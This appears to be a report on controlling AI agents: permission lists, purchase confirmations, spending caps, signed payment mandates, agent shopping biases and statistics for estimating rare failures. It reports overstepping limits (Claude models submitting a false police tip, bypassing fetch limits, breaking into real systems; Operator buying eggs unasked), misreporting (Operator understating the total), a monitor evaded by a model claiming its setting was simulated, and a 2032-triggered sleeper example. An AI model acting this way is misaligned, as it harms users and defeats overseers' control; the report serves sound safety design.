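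Claude left the name and contact fields empty, so it seems to have followed the rule on personal data. Whether a false tip is "destructive" is open to interpretation. The failure was in what the list covered, since software that enforced it by blocking logins, new accounts, personal data and purchases would also have let this submission through.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that a Claude model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission. A mask on the submit action would have prevented this, regardless of the model's reasoning about its task.

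Both cases appear in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026. Besides submitting sensitive forms, Claude models ran commands on an outside server, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in their web-fetching tool. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. It describes most of them as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task. The fetching cases matter to designers of lists because the software accepted each call and the agent still achieved something the limits should have prevented.

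Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic doesn't say how many incidents there were or in what share of runs they occurred. The cases therefore show that these gaps exist but not how often agents find them. Most were found in a review of past transcripts that began in July, so nothing had stopped the actions when they happened.

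Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. This is a very strict limit on support, removing the police form and every other real form. It also disrupts some evaluations that deliberately used the internet to grade Claude on real tasks. The company has also built new monitoring software, which blocked every described case when tested. That test was necessary, but it is weak evidence that the software will block future cases, because the designers already knew the cases they tested and the next harmful page may look different.

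### What the software can see

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that where a check runs determines which operations it can detect and which effects it can block. This is a serious problem for agents that use ordinary web browsers, because such an agent may have only a few tools, such as clicking, typing and scrolling. The agent can't do much unless the list permits clicking, but permitting clicking permits almost everything on the web. The command to click at a certain point on the screen is the same whether the button there adds eggs to the cart or buys them.

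An ordering tool is easier to restrict because its arguments include the product, quantity, price and address. The survey describes a system that maps an application's operations to the permissions they require, so that rules refer to resources and changes instead of raw commands. A designer can get much of the same benefit by giving the agent a few narrow tools and no general browser, but the agent then cannot use shops that don't support those tools.

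Checks further from the agent rely on different information. A bank can enforce a spending cap, as with the prepaid card described earlier, but it cannot tell whether the user wanted eggs. A police website can filter spam even if it cannot detect that an AI wrote the tip. In Philadelphia, the recipient's filter was the check that worked, although Anthropic could not have known in advance that it would.

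### Allow lists and deny lists

An allow list permits only the actions on it, while a deny list permits all actions except those on it. The difference matters when the designer overlooks some actions. Suppose a website offers 1,000 actions and the designer correctly classifies 900 as harmful or harmless but misses the other 100, two of which are harmful. A deny list lets both harmful actions through. An allow list blocks them, but it also blocks the 98 harmless ones.

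This makes an allow list much better than a deny list at preventing irreversible harm in an open environment, where new actions keep appearing. If a shop adds a button that repeats last week's order, an existing deny list permits it until someone updates the list, whereas an allow list blocks it from the start. But an allow list doesn't protect against an action that a designer wrongly approves. If the designer approves "submit form" after looking at a few practice pages, the allow list fails on the police site just as the deny list did.

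Allow lists can also make agents much less useful. If each of 15 steps in a task has a 2% chance of needing an action not on the list, about 26% of tasks will fail or stop for help. The company then has to review the requests and extend the list, and each extension allows new outcomes. After enough extensions, the list may be nearly as permissive as a deny list while still seeming strict. Using a narrow list for each task slows this down, but the company then has to trust a person or a model to write many more lists.

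Neither kind of list prevents harmful combinations of permitted actions. In the company from *Trident*, the root policy lets the agent read internal email and write to vendors on file, so it could send a colleague's salary details to a coffee chain. A designer can review 20 permitted tools one by one, but they form 400 ordered pairs and 8,000 sequences of three, and their effects also depend on the arguments. The survey describes systems that track the order of calls and the flow of values between them. These systems could block any message to a vendor that contains text from internal email, but that rule would also block a useful reply that quotes the vendor's invoice number from a colleague's message.

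*If Agents Were Angels* notes that some calls should not proceed automatically even if they pass the usual checks. For these, the designer can use the third answer in *Agentao*, which is to ask a person for confirmation. An agent that visits random pages should not have permission to submit forms at all, because nobody has looked at the pages first. It can still read a form and fill it in. If the test requires a submission, the developer can provide a copy of the page that does not send the form's contents anywhere.

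## What buying agents choose and when they must ask first

A user who sends an agent shopping may let it decide which product to buy and whether to buy at all. If the user asks for a good fitness watch, the agent can do its job by buying any of several, but if the user asks only for a comparison, it doesn't have permission to buy any of them.

Choosing which product to buy and deciding whether to ask first call for different limits. If the agent picks a slightly worse watch, the user loses a little money and can often return it, so a limit on the average loss is reasonable. A purchase the user never asked for is better suited to a limit that holds every time.

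### Choosing among eight products

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop called ACES to measure which products agents choose. Each page shows two rows of four products, all of one kind and based on real Amazon listings. The agent receives a screenshot and an instruction to pick a product that would suit a typical person. The run ends when it adds a product to the cart.

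For each of eight kinds of product, the researchers ran each agent 1,000 times, shuffling only the products' positions. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the Fitbit Inspire in 45% of runs, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it in about 25%. The standard error of the 45% share is 1.6 percentage points, so chance does not explain the gap. The agents never bought some products, including staplers by Amazon Basics and Arrow.

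All eight watches fit the instruction, so none of these choices breaks it. The agents also did well when the request set a definite limit. When it gave a budget or a brand that only one product matched, none of the three agents made an error. When it gave a color, Claude Sonnet 4 chose wrongly in 3.8% of runs and the other two never did.

The agents were less reliable at spotting a lower price when nobody had told them to look for one. In one test, eight listings were identical except that one cost 1% less. GPT-4.1 missed the cheaper one in 9.3% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4 in 0.5%, while the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed it in 63.7%. When all eight prices differed slightly, with a standard deviation of 30 cents, Claude Sonnet 4 missed the cheapest in 8.3% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 12.6%. In their explanations, the agents sometimes treated the listings as identical and sometimes dismissed the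 lower price as a display error. These errors mostly cost the user little, since missing a 1% discount loses only that 1%.

A product's position can cost buyers more. In another experiment, the researchers also randomized prices, ratings, review counts and badges. They then fitted the softmax formula at temperature 1 to the agents' choices, treating each product's score as the sum of contributions from its position and other features.

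The table shows how often each agent would pick each position if all eight products were identical. An agent with no position preference would pick each position 12.5% of the time.

| Position | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, first | 11.5% | 37.4% | 13.1% |
| Top row, second | 27.0% | 12.4% | 8.1% |
| Top row, third | 23.4% | 12.0% | 20.1% |
| Top row, fourth | 15.4% | 12.2% | 17.1% |
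| Bottom row, all four together | 22.7% | 26.0% | 41.5% |

For Claude Sonnet 4, a product's score rises by 1.224 if it is in the top row and falls by 1.623 times the natural logarithm of its price. The agent would therefore choose a product equally often if it moved from the bottom row to the top and its price rose to exp(1.224/1.623) = 2.13 times the original. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same move offsets a price increase of only 17%.

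### Random variation and systematic bias

Random variation is how much an agent's choices differ when it sees the same page repeatedly, and it comes mainly from sampling. Systematic bias is a steady preference for something the user does not care about, such as the top row. The Fitbit's 45% share does not show how much of either there was. Because of the shuffling, one lucky position cannot explain the share, but the agent could have made a weighted random choice on every page, or always chosen the Fitbit in some layouts and never in others. Rerunning each page many times would distinguish these two possibilities.

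Lowering the temperature reduces random variation but can strengthen a bias. If GPT-4.1 actually sampled from its fitted scores, halving the temperature would raise the top-left product's share of choices from 37% to 67% when all eight products are identical.

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, found large shifts in agents' choices at a temperature of 0.1, where sampling contributes little. They tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials, all at that temperature except for OpenAI's reasoning models, which ran at 1. In each trial, an agent compared two similar products and added one to the cart. The researchers varied which product it saw first and sometimes inserted a line such as "This product is a best seller!" Thirty people chose between the same pairs. Order, rating, price and inserted lines each shifted people's choices by 4 to 10 percentage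 points, while effects on agents reached more than 90 points. A strong response to which page loaded first is much harder to defend than a strong response to price or rating, which a user may want.

Instructions did not remove the position effects in ACES. Telling the agents to ignore position made no significant difference for Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 and weakened only some of Gemini's preferences. When the agents were also told to prioritize price, all three became much more sensitive to price, but position still affected their choices. The effects also appeared when the agents received a plain text list with no images.

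A developer can convert position bias into random variation by shuffling the products before the model reads them. The developer can then run the model on several shuffles and take the product it chooses most often. This does not correct a bias toward a badge or a phrase, because the badge or phrase stays with the product in every shuffle. An "Overall Pick" badge would raise a product's share from 10% to 24% with Claude Sonnet 4 and to 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

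Sellers can exploit such preferences. Allouah and colleagues had a second model rewrite the title of one product in each category without inventing features. Three quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, but one made GPT-4.1 choose a mousepad 21.8 percentage points more often. An agent that chooses consistently can still buy a product because its listing is better worded.

An update to the model can also change what an agent buys. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final version, the Fitbit Versa's share fell by 25 percentage points, and a different office lamp became the most common choice. The model also went from slightly favoring the bottom row to favoring the top. Between August and September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant change, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for the top row grew.

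These models are old, and the ACES tests did not use the extended reasoning mode that some of them offer, which lets a model work through a problem at length before answering. Newer models may well miss fewer bargains, since the newest model in each family missed the 1% discount less often than its predecessors. Position effects seem less likely to improve, because Google's update reversed one instead of removing it. A company that wants to know how its current agent chooses would have to repeat the shuffled tests after every update.

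### Eggs nobody ordered

The Operator purchase mentioned at the start of this report went wrong on both decisions. Geoffrey Fowler of the *Washington Post* describes it in an article that the NZ Herald republished. He asked the agent to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and gave it an address. The agent needed to log in to grocery delivery services, which also gave it access to the credit cards saved there.

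Operator first found eggs for $5.99 on the site Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price. Instead, the agent switched to Instacart, and Fowler walked away from the computer. A few minutes later, a credit card app reported a purchase.

The eggs cost $13.19, more than twice the price on the first site. Delivery added $7.99, service fees $4, priority handling $3, a tip $3 and a bag 25 cents, for a total of $31.43. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* dates the purchase to February 7, 2025 and lists it as made without the user's consent.

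OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for confirmation before any purchase. The company told Fowler that the agent had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, and that it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". It also promised to tighten the confirmation requirements and better detect ambiguous situations in which the agent should ask.

Buying a cheaper dozen would have been a better choice, but it would still have been unauthorized. Fowler's permission to add eggs to a cart may have made matters worse, because it left the agent one step from placing an order. Only one run is on record, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the agent would have bought the eggs every time or once in a thousand attempts.

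The agent also reported the total as $19.68, probably because the checkout screen hid some of the fees. Asking for approval protects the user only if the request is accurate, and a request with that figure would have shown Fowler a price almost $12 too low.

### When the model decides whether to ask

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), published about two weeks before the egg purchase, describes an initial test of the agent on 100 typical tasks with no safeguards. The agent made 13 errors, eight of which a user could reverse within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or potentially serious, and included an email to the wrong person, the wrong item in a food order and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

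OpenAI then had the agent ask the user to confirm before finalizing actions that affect the outside world. On 607 test tasks, it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have, on average. OpenAI estimates that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. If that reduction applied equally to all errors, serious errors would fall from five per 100 tasks to one per 200. These figures describe a research preview from January 2025 and are not estimates for agents on sale in late 2026.

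Asking for confirmation is itself an action the model chooses, so it can fail to ask. An agent that randomly skips 8% of needed confirmations, and makes one purchase a week that needs confirmation, has about a 99% chance of buying something without asking within a year. Most of those purchases may be correct, but the user loses the chance to stop the ones that are not.

The same 92% could also result from a systematic failure. The agent might ask every time on 92% of tasks and never on the rest, perhaps because it does not recognize some buttons as purchases. It would then fail to ask whenever a user's task involved one of those buttons, which could happen every week for some users and never for others.

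The agent may also be more likely to skip the question when it is making a mistake. Suppose it makes 100 purchases, asks before 92 of them and gets five wrong. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, it makes an average of 0.4 wrong purchases without asking. But if it mistakes a "buy now" button for a link to the delivery options, it buys the item without realizing it should ask, and all five wrong purchases could go through this way. A shield outside the model can require the agent to ask whenever it calls the order tool, regardless of how the model interprets the page.

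Besides requiring confirmations, OpenAI barred Operator from some tasks entirely, including buying stocks. It trained Operator to refuse others, such as banking transactions, and Operator refused in 94% of test cases. On certain sensitive sites, such as email services, the software paused the agent when the user became inactive or left the page. This pause does not depend on the model's judgment about a particular action, but a user can keep a page open without reading it.

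### When people stop reading

A confirmation also fails if the person approves a wrong action. Approval fatigue is the tendency of people who receive many requests to approve them without checking. If r is the share of wrong actions about which the agent asks, and c is the share of those that the user then catches, the share that still goes through is

1 − r × c.

The table compares an agent that decides when to ask with a checkout that always requires approval.

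| Who triggers the question | Wrong actions asked about (r) | Caught by the user (c) | Wrong actions that go through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 92% | 100% | 8% |
| Model | 92% | 90% | 17% |
| Model | 92% | 50% | 54% |
| Checkout | 100% | 90% | 10% |
| Checkout | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Moving the decision from the model to the checkout removes a large part of the remaining risk when users read carefully, but helps very little when they catch only half of the wrong actions. A designer could even make things worse by raising r, the share of wrong actions the agent asks about, at the expense of c, the share of those that users catch. If asking about every click covers 99% of wrong actions, but tired users notice only 60% of those, about 41% of all wrong actions go through.

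Operator provides only indirect evidence on this point. OpenAI's 92% figure measures how often the agent asked questions, not how carefully anyone answered them. Fowler considered the agent's constant pauses for information one of its biggest limitations, and was away from the screen when it bought the eggs. This suggests that people who delegate a chore don't want to watch it being done, but one journalist's week with an early product can't show how quickly attention declines.

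Users' incentives still give us a reason to expect this problem. If 99 of 100 proposed orders are correct, a user who approves them all without reading saves time on 99 and gets one wrong order. As agents improve, careful checking catches fewer errors, so users may check less carefully and become less likely to catch the errors that remain.

Designers can respond by asking less often and making each question easier to answer. A grocery agent does not need approval to search or to fill a cart it can empty again. Before paying, it could ask "Pay Instacart $31.43, including $18.24 in fees and tip?" instead of "Proceed with your order?", so that the user sees at once that fees and tip make up more than half the total.

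### A checkout that waits

Developers can build a checkout so that payment is impossible without the user's approval. The agent fills the cart but has no usable card. The payment service gets the total from the shop, shows it to the user directly, and releases the money only after the user approves. The approval should cover only that shop, cart and total, so that a user who agrees to pay $13.19 for eggs has not agreed to pay $31.43 with delivery.

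This guarantees a limit on unapproved payments as long as the agent has no other way to pay. Fowler's delivery accounts had saved cards, so adding an approval screen to the agent's own software would not have helped if Operator could still press Instacart's order button. Fowler would have had to remove the saved cards, or the card company would have had to hold every charge for approval. A free trial that later becomes a paid subscription can also get around the limit, unless the payment service asks for approval before the first charge.

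Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that Bank of America believes a human should approve money leaving an account. The bank is limiting agents' access to deposits while it works out who is liable for payments that an AI authorizes.

Asking first makes the agent wait. An agent that buys concert tickets at midnight is of little use if its owner is asleep and has to approve the purchase. The owner could approve a particular concert, a maximum price and a number of tickets in advance. This keeps the decision with a person but brings back the problem of how precisely the request has to describe the purchase.

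### Spending caps

A spending cap limits the damage when an agent buys something without approval or a user approves a purchase carelessly. In Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, Aaron Painter, who heads the company Nametag, recommends giving an agent a dedicated checking account with a limited balance. Like the prepaid card described earlier, this guarantees a limit only if the account cannot be overdrawn. Painter also advises turning on real-time alerts. Fowler got an alert about the eggs within minutes, but only after the purchase.

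A cap blocks purchases based on price, regardless of whether they are good or bad. The egg order would have gone through under a $40 cap but not under a $20 one. A cap low enough to stop every unwanted order would also stop most of the shopping.

Caps are more useful when combined with approvals. Suppose a household's agent places 100 orders a year, 80 of them for less than $20. If it needs approval only for orders of $20 or more, the household answers 20 questions instead of 100 and has time to read them. The agent could still place any number of small orders, or split a $36 order into two of $18. A separate cap of $50 a month on unapproved spending limits that spending to $600 a year, however the agent divides its purchases.

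### What a signed mandate records

A payment mandate is a digitally signed record of what a user has authorized an agent to buy. The signature lets other companies check who issued the record and whether anyone has altered it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol creates records that can show, in a dispute, what information each participant received.

In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel explains why ordinary records are not enough. A user asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The shop's records show an order from the user's account, the agent provider's show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's show the charge. All of them may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the task.

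Many agents access a shop with a token, a piece of data that the shop accepts as proof of permission. A token that the user approved weeks ago for a different task can still permit a checkout today. Even if the user has told the agent not to buy, the shop sees only a valid token, because that instruction stays with the agent's provider.

Luitel proposes linking these records. The provider would sign a record naming the user's account, the agent and the task. The provider would also turn the request into limits that other systems can enforce, such as 15 minutes of searching and no purchase, and the user would approve them before the agent starts. Software would then check each action against the limits. If the shop required such a record and rejected any order outside its limits, the unwanted shirt purchase would fail.

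The check before each action prevents an unauthorized purchase. Without it, a signed record only makes the dispute easier to resolve afterward. The record also depends on how accurately the model translates the user's request into permissions. If a model turns "find me a shirt" into permission to spend $30, and the user approves without reading, the signed record will show that the user agreed to the spending, even though they only asked the agent to find a shirt.

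A mandate also doesn't ensure that the agent chooses well. Permission to buy "a good fitness watch for up to $100" covers a watch that the agent chose mainly because it was in the top row. The user can complain about the watch, but the signed record is evidence that the agent was authorized to buy it.

The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users under limited, revocable authority to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct the US standards agency NIST to identify or develop ways to verify that a user delegated authority to an agent. But Luitel points out in Fortune that the bill does not expressly require evidence linking the user's request to the final charge across the companies involved.

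A bank may see what an agent spent but not what its user authorized. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports on a November conference session about how banks could verify what shoppers had delegated.

### Who pays for a wrong purchase

In September 2026, six banks, including NatWest, Bank of America and ING, warned that shopping agents could increase fraud, scams and data breaches. According to The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026), their joint report found that customers were enthusiastic about the technology but feared that agents would buy the wrong thing or spend too much. They also did not know whether they were protected or whom to contact if something went wrong.

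The banks pointed to agents that ask for card details and type them directly into websites, or steer users toward payment methods with weaker protections. They plan to discuss several proposals with policymakers, including mandatory disclosure when an agent takes part in a transaction. With disclosure, a bank would know that software placed the order, which would help it decide when to ask for extra approval, but it still would not know whether the customer had wanted the purchase.

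For now, the customer often pays when an agent buys the wrong thing. In a November 2026 Kiplinger article, the journalist Sean Jackson compares using an agent to lending someone a credit card, where the bank treats the purchase as authorized even if that person buys the wrong thing. He names American Express as the only card provider that offered protection against incorrect purchases by AI.

Several large US banks have told customers in writing that they are responsible for their AI agents, or have advised against using agents. *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the bank holds customers responsible for what their agents do with their money. Citi's user agreement now warns against using outside agents on its online and mobile platforms, according to *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026). *Major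 US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (Collins, 2026) describes the banks' message as a warning that customers are on their own if an agent makes a mistake or someone hacks it.

The banks have reason to be cautious, because they cannot see the user's instructions and do not control the agent. Blocking an agent from an account protects the customer from a mistaken transfer. But the banks also have a commercial interest in keeping agents out, because they could lose deposits. Albu reports that US lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest.

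State authorities may not accept this division of losses. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting the losses to customers.

Who pays for an agent's mistaken purchases affects safety as well as fairness. Suppose an agent places an unwanted $30 order once in 200 tasks, an average loss of 15 cents per task. If customers bear the loss, the agent's provider has little direct financial reason to add a checkout that requires approval. If the provider bears it, any safeguard that prevents these orders for less than 15 cents per task pays for itself. Making the bank pay would be less effective unless the bank could see what the user had authorized, because its simplest way to avoid the loss is to refuse agents altogether.

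A refund also cannot repair every mistake in OpenAI's 2025 test. It covers the wrong item in a food order, but not an email sent to the wrong person or a dose of medicine the user missed because of a wrong date. When a refund can't repair the mistake, having someone check the action beforehand matters more than who pays afterward.

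## Estimating how often an agent will do something unacceptable

How much supervision an agent needs depends on how often it would do harm without any, and a developer can learn very little about that from one good run. Suppose a developer watches a shopping agent once, and it compares prices and stops without buying anything. An agent that buys without permission 90% of the time would still pass this test one time in ten. At the usual 95% confidence level, a single clean run rules out only failure rates above 95%.

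In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much harmful behavior a test can miss when it takes only one answer per request. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models with safety training. They first took one answer per request, always using the most likely token, and then 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1. Another model judged which answers were harmful.

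| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of this increase could come from the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one of 10,000 safe answers about 63% of the time. But the same judge flagged nothing for 82% of the requests to Olmo-3-7B, so its error rate can't be that high on every model.

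### At least one success and success every time

Researchers summarize repeated runs in two opposite ways. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k tries succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and pass^k = pᵏ.

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 99.99% chance of succeeding at least once in four independent tries (pass@4) and a 65.6% chance of succeeding in all four (pass^4). Pass@4 matters when failed tries can be discarded, as with code, and pass^4 matters when they cannot, as with grocery orders.

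The difference between the two measures depends on how the failures are spread across tasks. Both agents in this table succeed in 90% of all tries:

| Agent | One try | At least one of four | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 90% | 99.99% | 65.6% |
| Always succeeds on nine tasks in ten, never on the tenth | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A wide gap between pass@k and pass^k means that results vary from run to run. If the gap is narrow, the agent's errors are consistent, but they may still be frequent.

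Researchers estimate these measures from n recorded runs by considering every set of k runs. If five of six runs succeeded, every set of four includes a success, so pass@4 is 100%. Only 5 of the 15 sets contain only successes, so pass^4 is 33%.

The n runs have to be separate attempts. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pass@k*, object to benchmark software that instead counts unit tests, which are automated checks on parts of a single program. An agent that writes one program, which passes four of ten tests, gets a pass@5 of 97.6% this way, although its only attempt failed. In simulated data for three agents, this mistake produced scores of 96% to 98% when the correct scores were 0% to 12.5%. Most of this evidence is synthetic, but in a small pilot on five real repair tasks, a coding agent passed 80% of the hidden tests on average and fully solved only one task. Counting steps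 would be the equivalent mistake with a shopping agent. An agent that takes 19 correct steps and then sends the order to the wrong address would get a 95% success rate, even though the episode failed.

Jiang and colleagues call their corrected measure reliability@k, but an agent still needs only one success in k attempts to pass. An agent that fails four times in five would score 67% on reliability@5.

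*Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti et al., 2026) reports both kinds of measure for web agents. Each agent ran three times on 187 tasks in a simulated online shop. The table gives the results for a plain agent with no added memory.

| Model | Average run | Succeeded in any of three runs | Succeeded in all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.8% | 54.0% | 42.3% |
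| Qwen 3.6-27B | 46.0% | 54.0% | 38.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38.5% | 46.5% | 27.8% |

About four fifths of the tasks had the same result in all three runs with GPT-5.4-mini. The other 35 had different results from run to run. The total score does not show this variation, because its standard deviation between runs was only 0.9 percentage points. Hajimiri and colleagues attribute such differences in task results to the model's sampling and hardware, and to timeouts, slow pages and server errors.

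The newest models show the same contrast on much easier work. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) has 544 short questions that people find simple, such as counting the mugs in a picture, arranged in 136 groups of four close variants. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The strictest measure requires a model to answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

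| Model | One try | At least one of four | All four | All 16 in a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models averaged 85.8% on the strictest measure. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on one try and by 29.4 points on 16 tries. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model failed every time, and the rest from questions it failed only sometimes. GPT-6.2 Astra's first three figures are almost identical, so nearly all its errors were consistent, and rerunning the same questions would reveal few new errors.

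Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some earlier model had failed, and the models answered in a single reply without tools, so these percentages don't estimate everyday reliability. But 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which is a worrying weakness in an agent that reads checkout pages from screenshots. Extra reasoning did little to fix this. Switching Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort raised its score on the strictest measure from 55% to 97.5% for mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% for vision.

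None of these measures separates harmless failures from harmful ones. A shopping agent that gives up and one that orders ten cartons of eggs both fail the task, so a safety test has to count unacceptable outcomes separately.

### What a clean record proves

By the formula given earlier for repeated steps, an agent that does something unacceptable with probability p per trial has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of a clean record over n independent trials. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

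(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

A developer who wants to show that the rate is below one in a million therefore needs about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the developer needs about 4.7 million. At a minute each, three million trials would take one computer nearly six years. A thousand computers could finish in about two days, but the shop would have to be simulated.

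A developer can also make the test results misleading by retesting until an agent passes. An agent with a true failure rate of 3/n has a 5% chance of showing no failures in n trials. If a developer makes ten small changes, none of which helps, and runs a fresh set of n trials after each, there is a 40% chance that at least one set shows no failures.

The rule also assumes that somebody notices every failure. If a monitor catches only half of them, a clean record leaves an upper bound of 6/n. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. The search had missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic later tried one of its monitors on the most serious case. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model kept writing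 that its surroundings were simulated. When the researchers hid that reasoning from the monitor, it flagged about half of the actions.

### Repeated pages and changing ones

Trials that resemble one another provide much less evidence than the same number of independent trials. Suppose a developer runs a shopping agent 50 times on each of 20 checkout pages and sees no unwanted order. If the agent's errors depend entirely on the page, these 1,000 trials test only 20 cases, and up to 14% of all pages could still cause a failure.

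In practice the dependence is usually partial. With m runs per page and a correlation of ρ between the results of two runs on the same page, n runs carry roughly as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.2, the thousand runs are worth about 93, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to about 3%. Kelly and colleagues found correlations of 0.09 to 0.20 between variants of the same question in the 12 best models, so even pages that differ slightly may not count as fully separate tests. The developer would learn more from running the agent once on each of a thousand different pages.

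Using several models does not guarantee that their errors are independent either. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on four variants of a spatial puzzle. Fifteen models failed on one variant, while the other three variants caused few errors. If a company has a second model check the first, both could misread the same page.

The bound also applies only to the mix of situations in the test. If an agent passes three million trials, and then 1% of shops adopt a new checkout page on which it places an unwanted order 5% of the time, its overall failure rate becomes 500 in a million. The earlier trials were sound, but they did not include the new page. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) says a central reason to study rare catastrophic failures is that they can become much more likely when conditions change. Hilton's extreme example is a model that behaves normally until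 it detects that the year is 2032, so no amount of ordinary testing before then would expose it.

Much smaller changes can matter too. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In a live test by Jiang and colleagues, two coding agents used the same Claude model and differed only in the name their instructions gave them. One scored 98.8% and the other 79.3%.

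### Measuring rare acts with fewer runs

Importance sampling reduces the number of trials by making the rare act common and then correcting for the change. Researchers alter the model so that it misbehaves more often, sample from the altered version, and weight each bad output x by

(probability of x under the original model) / (probability of x under the altered model).

Suppose the original agent places an unwanted order once in 10,000 runs. The altered agent does so in a fifth of its runs, and each such order is 2,000 times as likely as under the original. In 500 runs, the altered agent places about 100 unwanted orders. Counting each as 1/2,000 of an order gives a total of 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of one in 10,000. The original agent would most likely place no unwanted orders in 500 runs.

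Angell and colleagues altered a model by adding a pattern to its internal activity that weakened its tendency to refuse. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, retrained the model's weights instead and estimated the probabilities of events as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling in the setting that was easiest to check. Those events were simple properties of short texts, and the two models tested were tiny by current standards.

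The method can badly underestimate a risk if the altered model misbehaves in too few ways. Suppose half of an agent's unwanted orders come from misreading buttons and half from accepting free trials. If the altered version almost never accepts a free trial, most estimates will be about half the true rate.

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, avoid the weights by blending a model with a version that no longer refuses requests. They measure how often several blends comply and extend the trend to the original model. On a small Qwen model, the logarithm of the compliance rate fell in roughly a straight line as the blend approached the original. The method identified the prompts that would get the model to comply at least once in 100,000 runs as well as plain sampling did with up to 30 times as many runs. This tests whether the method can tell risky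 prompts from safe ones, which is easier than estimating each rate accurately. The trend may not be a straight line in other settings.

All three methods need access to a model's internals or its full token probabilities, which a company that rents a closed model usually cannot get. The experiments covered written answers, not agents that act over many steps.

### From a test set to a deployment

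The methods above estimate the rate of unacceptable actions in one fixed situation. A deployed agent faces many situations, and a few of them may carry most of the risk. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a small test to forecast how bad the worst situation in a much larger deployment will be.

For each query in the test, they measure an elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behavior. They convert each probability p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small values. In the upper tail, the share of queries that exceed a given score follows an approximately straight line on a logarithmic scale:

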